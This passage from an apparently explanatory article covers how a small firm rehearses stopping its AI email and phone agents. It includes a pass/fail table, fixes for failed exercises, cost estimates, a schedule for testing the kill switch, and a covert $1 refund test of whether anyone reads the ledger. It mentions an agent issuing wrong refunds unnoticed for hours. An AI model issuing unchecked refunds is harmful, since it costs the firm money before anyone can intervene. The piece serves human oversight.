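| Open an export | Instructions and history found in 9 minutes: pass | Only the vendor can supply transcripts: fail | Files opened in 5 minutes: pass |
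| Passed | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The totals are a poor guide to what the firm should fix first. The email agent passed four exercises but failed the one on limiting how much money it can give away. Giving the assistant her own administrator login, with codes sent to her phone, might take ten minutes.

The phone agent's failures need different remedies. The midnight copy of the calendar was 11 hours old when the office needed it, and the limit was one hour, so somebody has to schedule copies more often. Voicemail and a quick return call may be enough for the missed caller. Only the vendor can provide the transcripts, so the owner should ask for them in writing and see how long they take to arrive. For the quote script, the firm has to update the saved copy to use a current model and rerun its tests. After making these fixes, the firm has to repeat only the exercises it failed.

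### The cost and how often to repeat it

A rehearsal that takes three people four hours, at $25 an hour each, costs the firm $300. If it only helped the firm stop the email agent an hour sooner, it would save about $250 on a night when one message in four led to a wrong refund, less than it costs. The rehearsal is worth doing mainly because it can uncover a complete failure, such as a backup that won't open or a deputy who can't log in.

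Running the full morning's test once a year is probably enough. Testing the stop takes minutes, so the firm could repeat that part every three months, and also whenever an administrator leaves or a vendor changes its login. At least one of those stop tests should be out of hours. The owner could agree the month with the assistant but not the day, then ring her at nine on a Saturday evening and ask her to stop the email agent from home.

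### Testing whether anyone notices

The rehearsal begins when somebody gives the order to stop, so it leaves out the longest part of a real incident, which is noticing the problem. In the earlier example of a bad night, noticing the wrong refunds took 14 of the 15 hours. A second survey from the Cloud Security Alliance, which the AI security company Zenity commissioned, found that organisations take hours and even days to detect and respond to incidents involving agents. Meghji thinks most banks have never defined what abnormal behaviour would look like, so nobody would use the switch until the damage was done.

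The owner can test whether anyone reads the ledger by paying $1 on his own card against a made-up job one evening, refunding it without giving a reason, and telling nobody. The firm passes if someone asks him about the refund by nine the next morning. If nobody has asked after a week, nobody is reading the ledger, and a faster way to stop the agent would make little difference.
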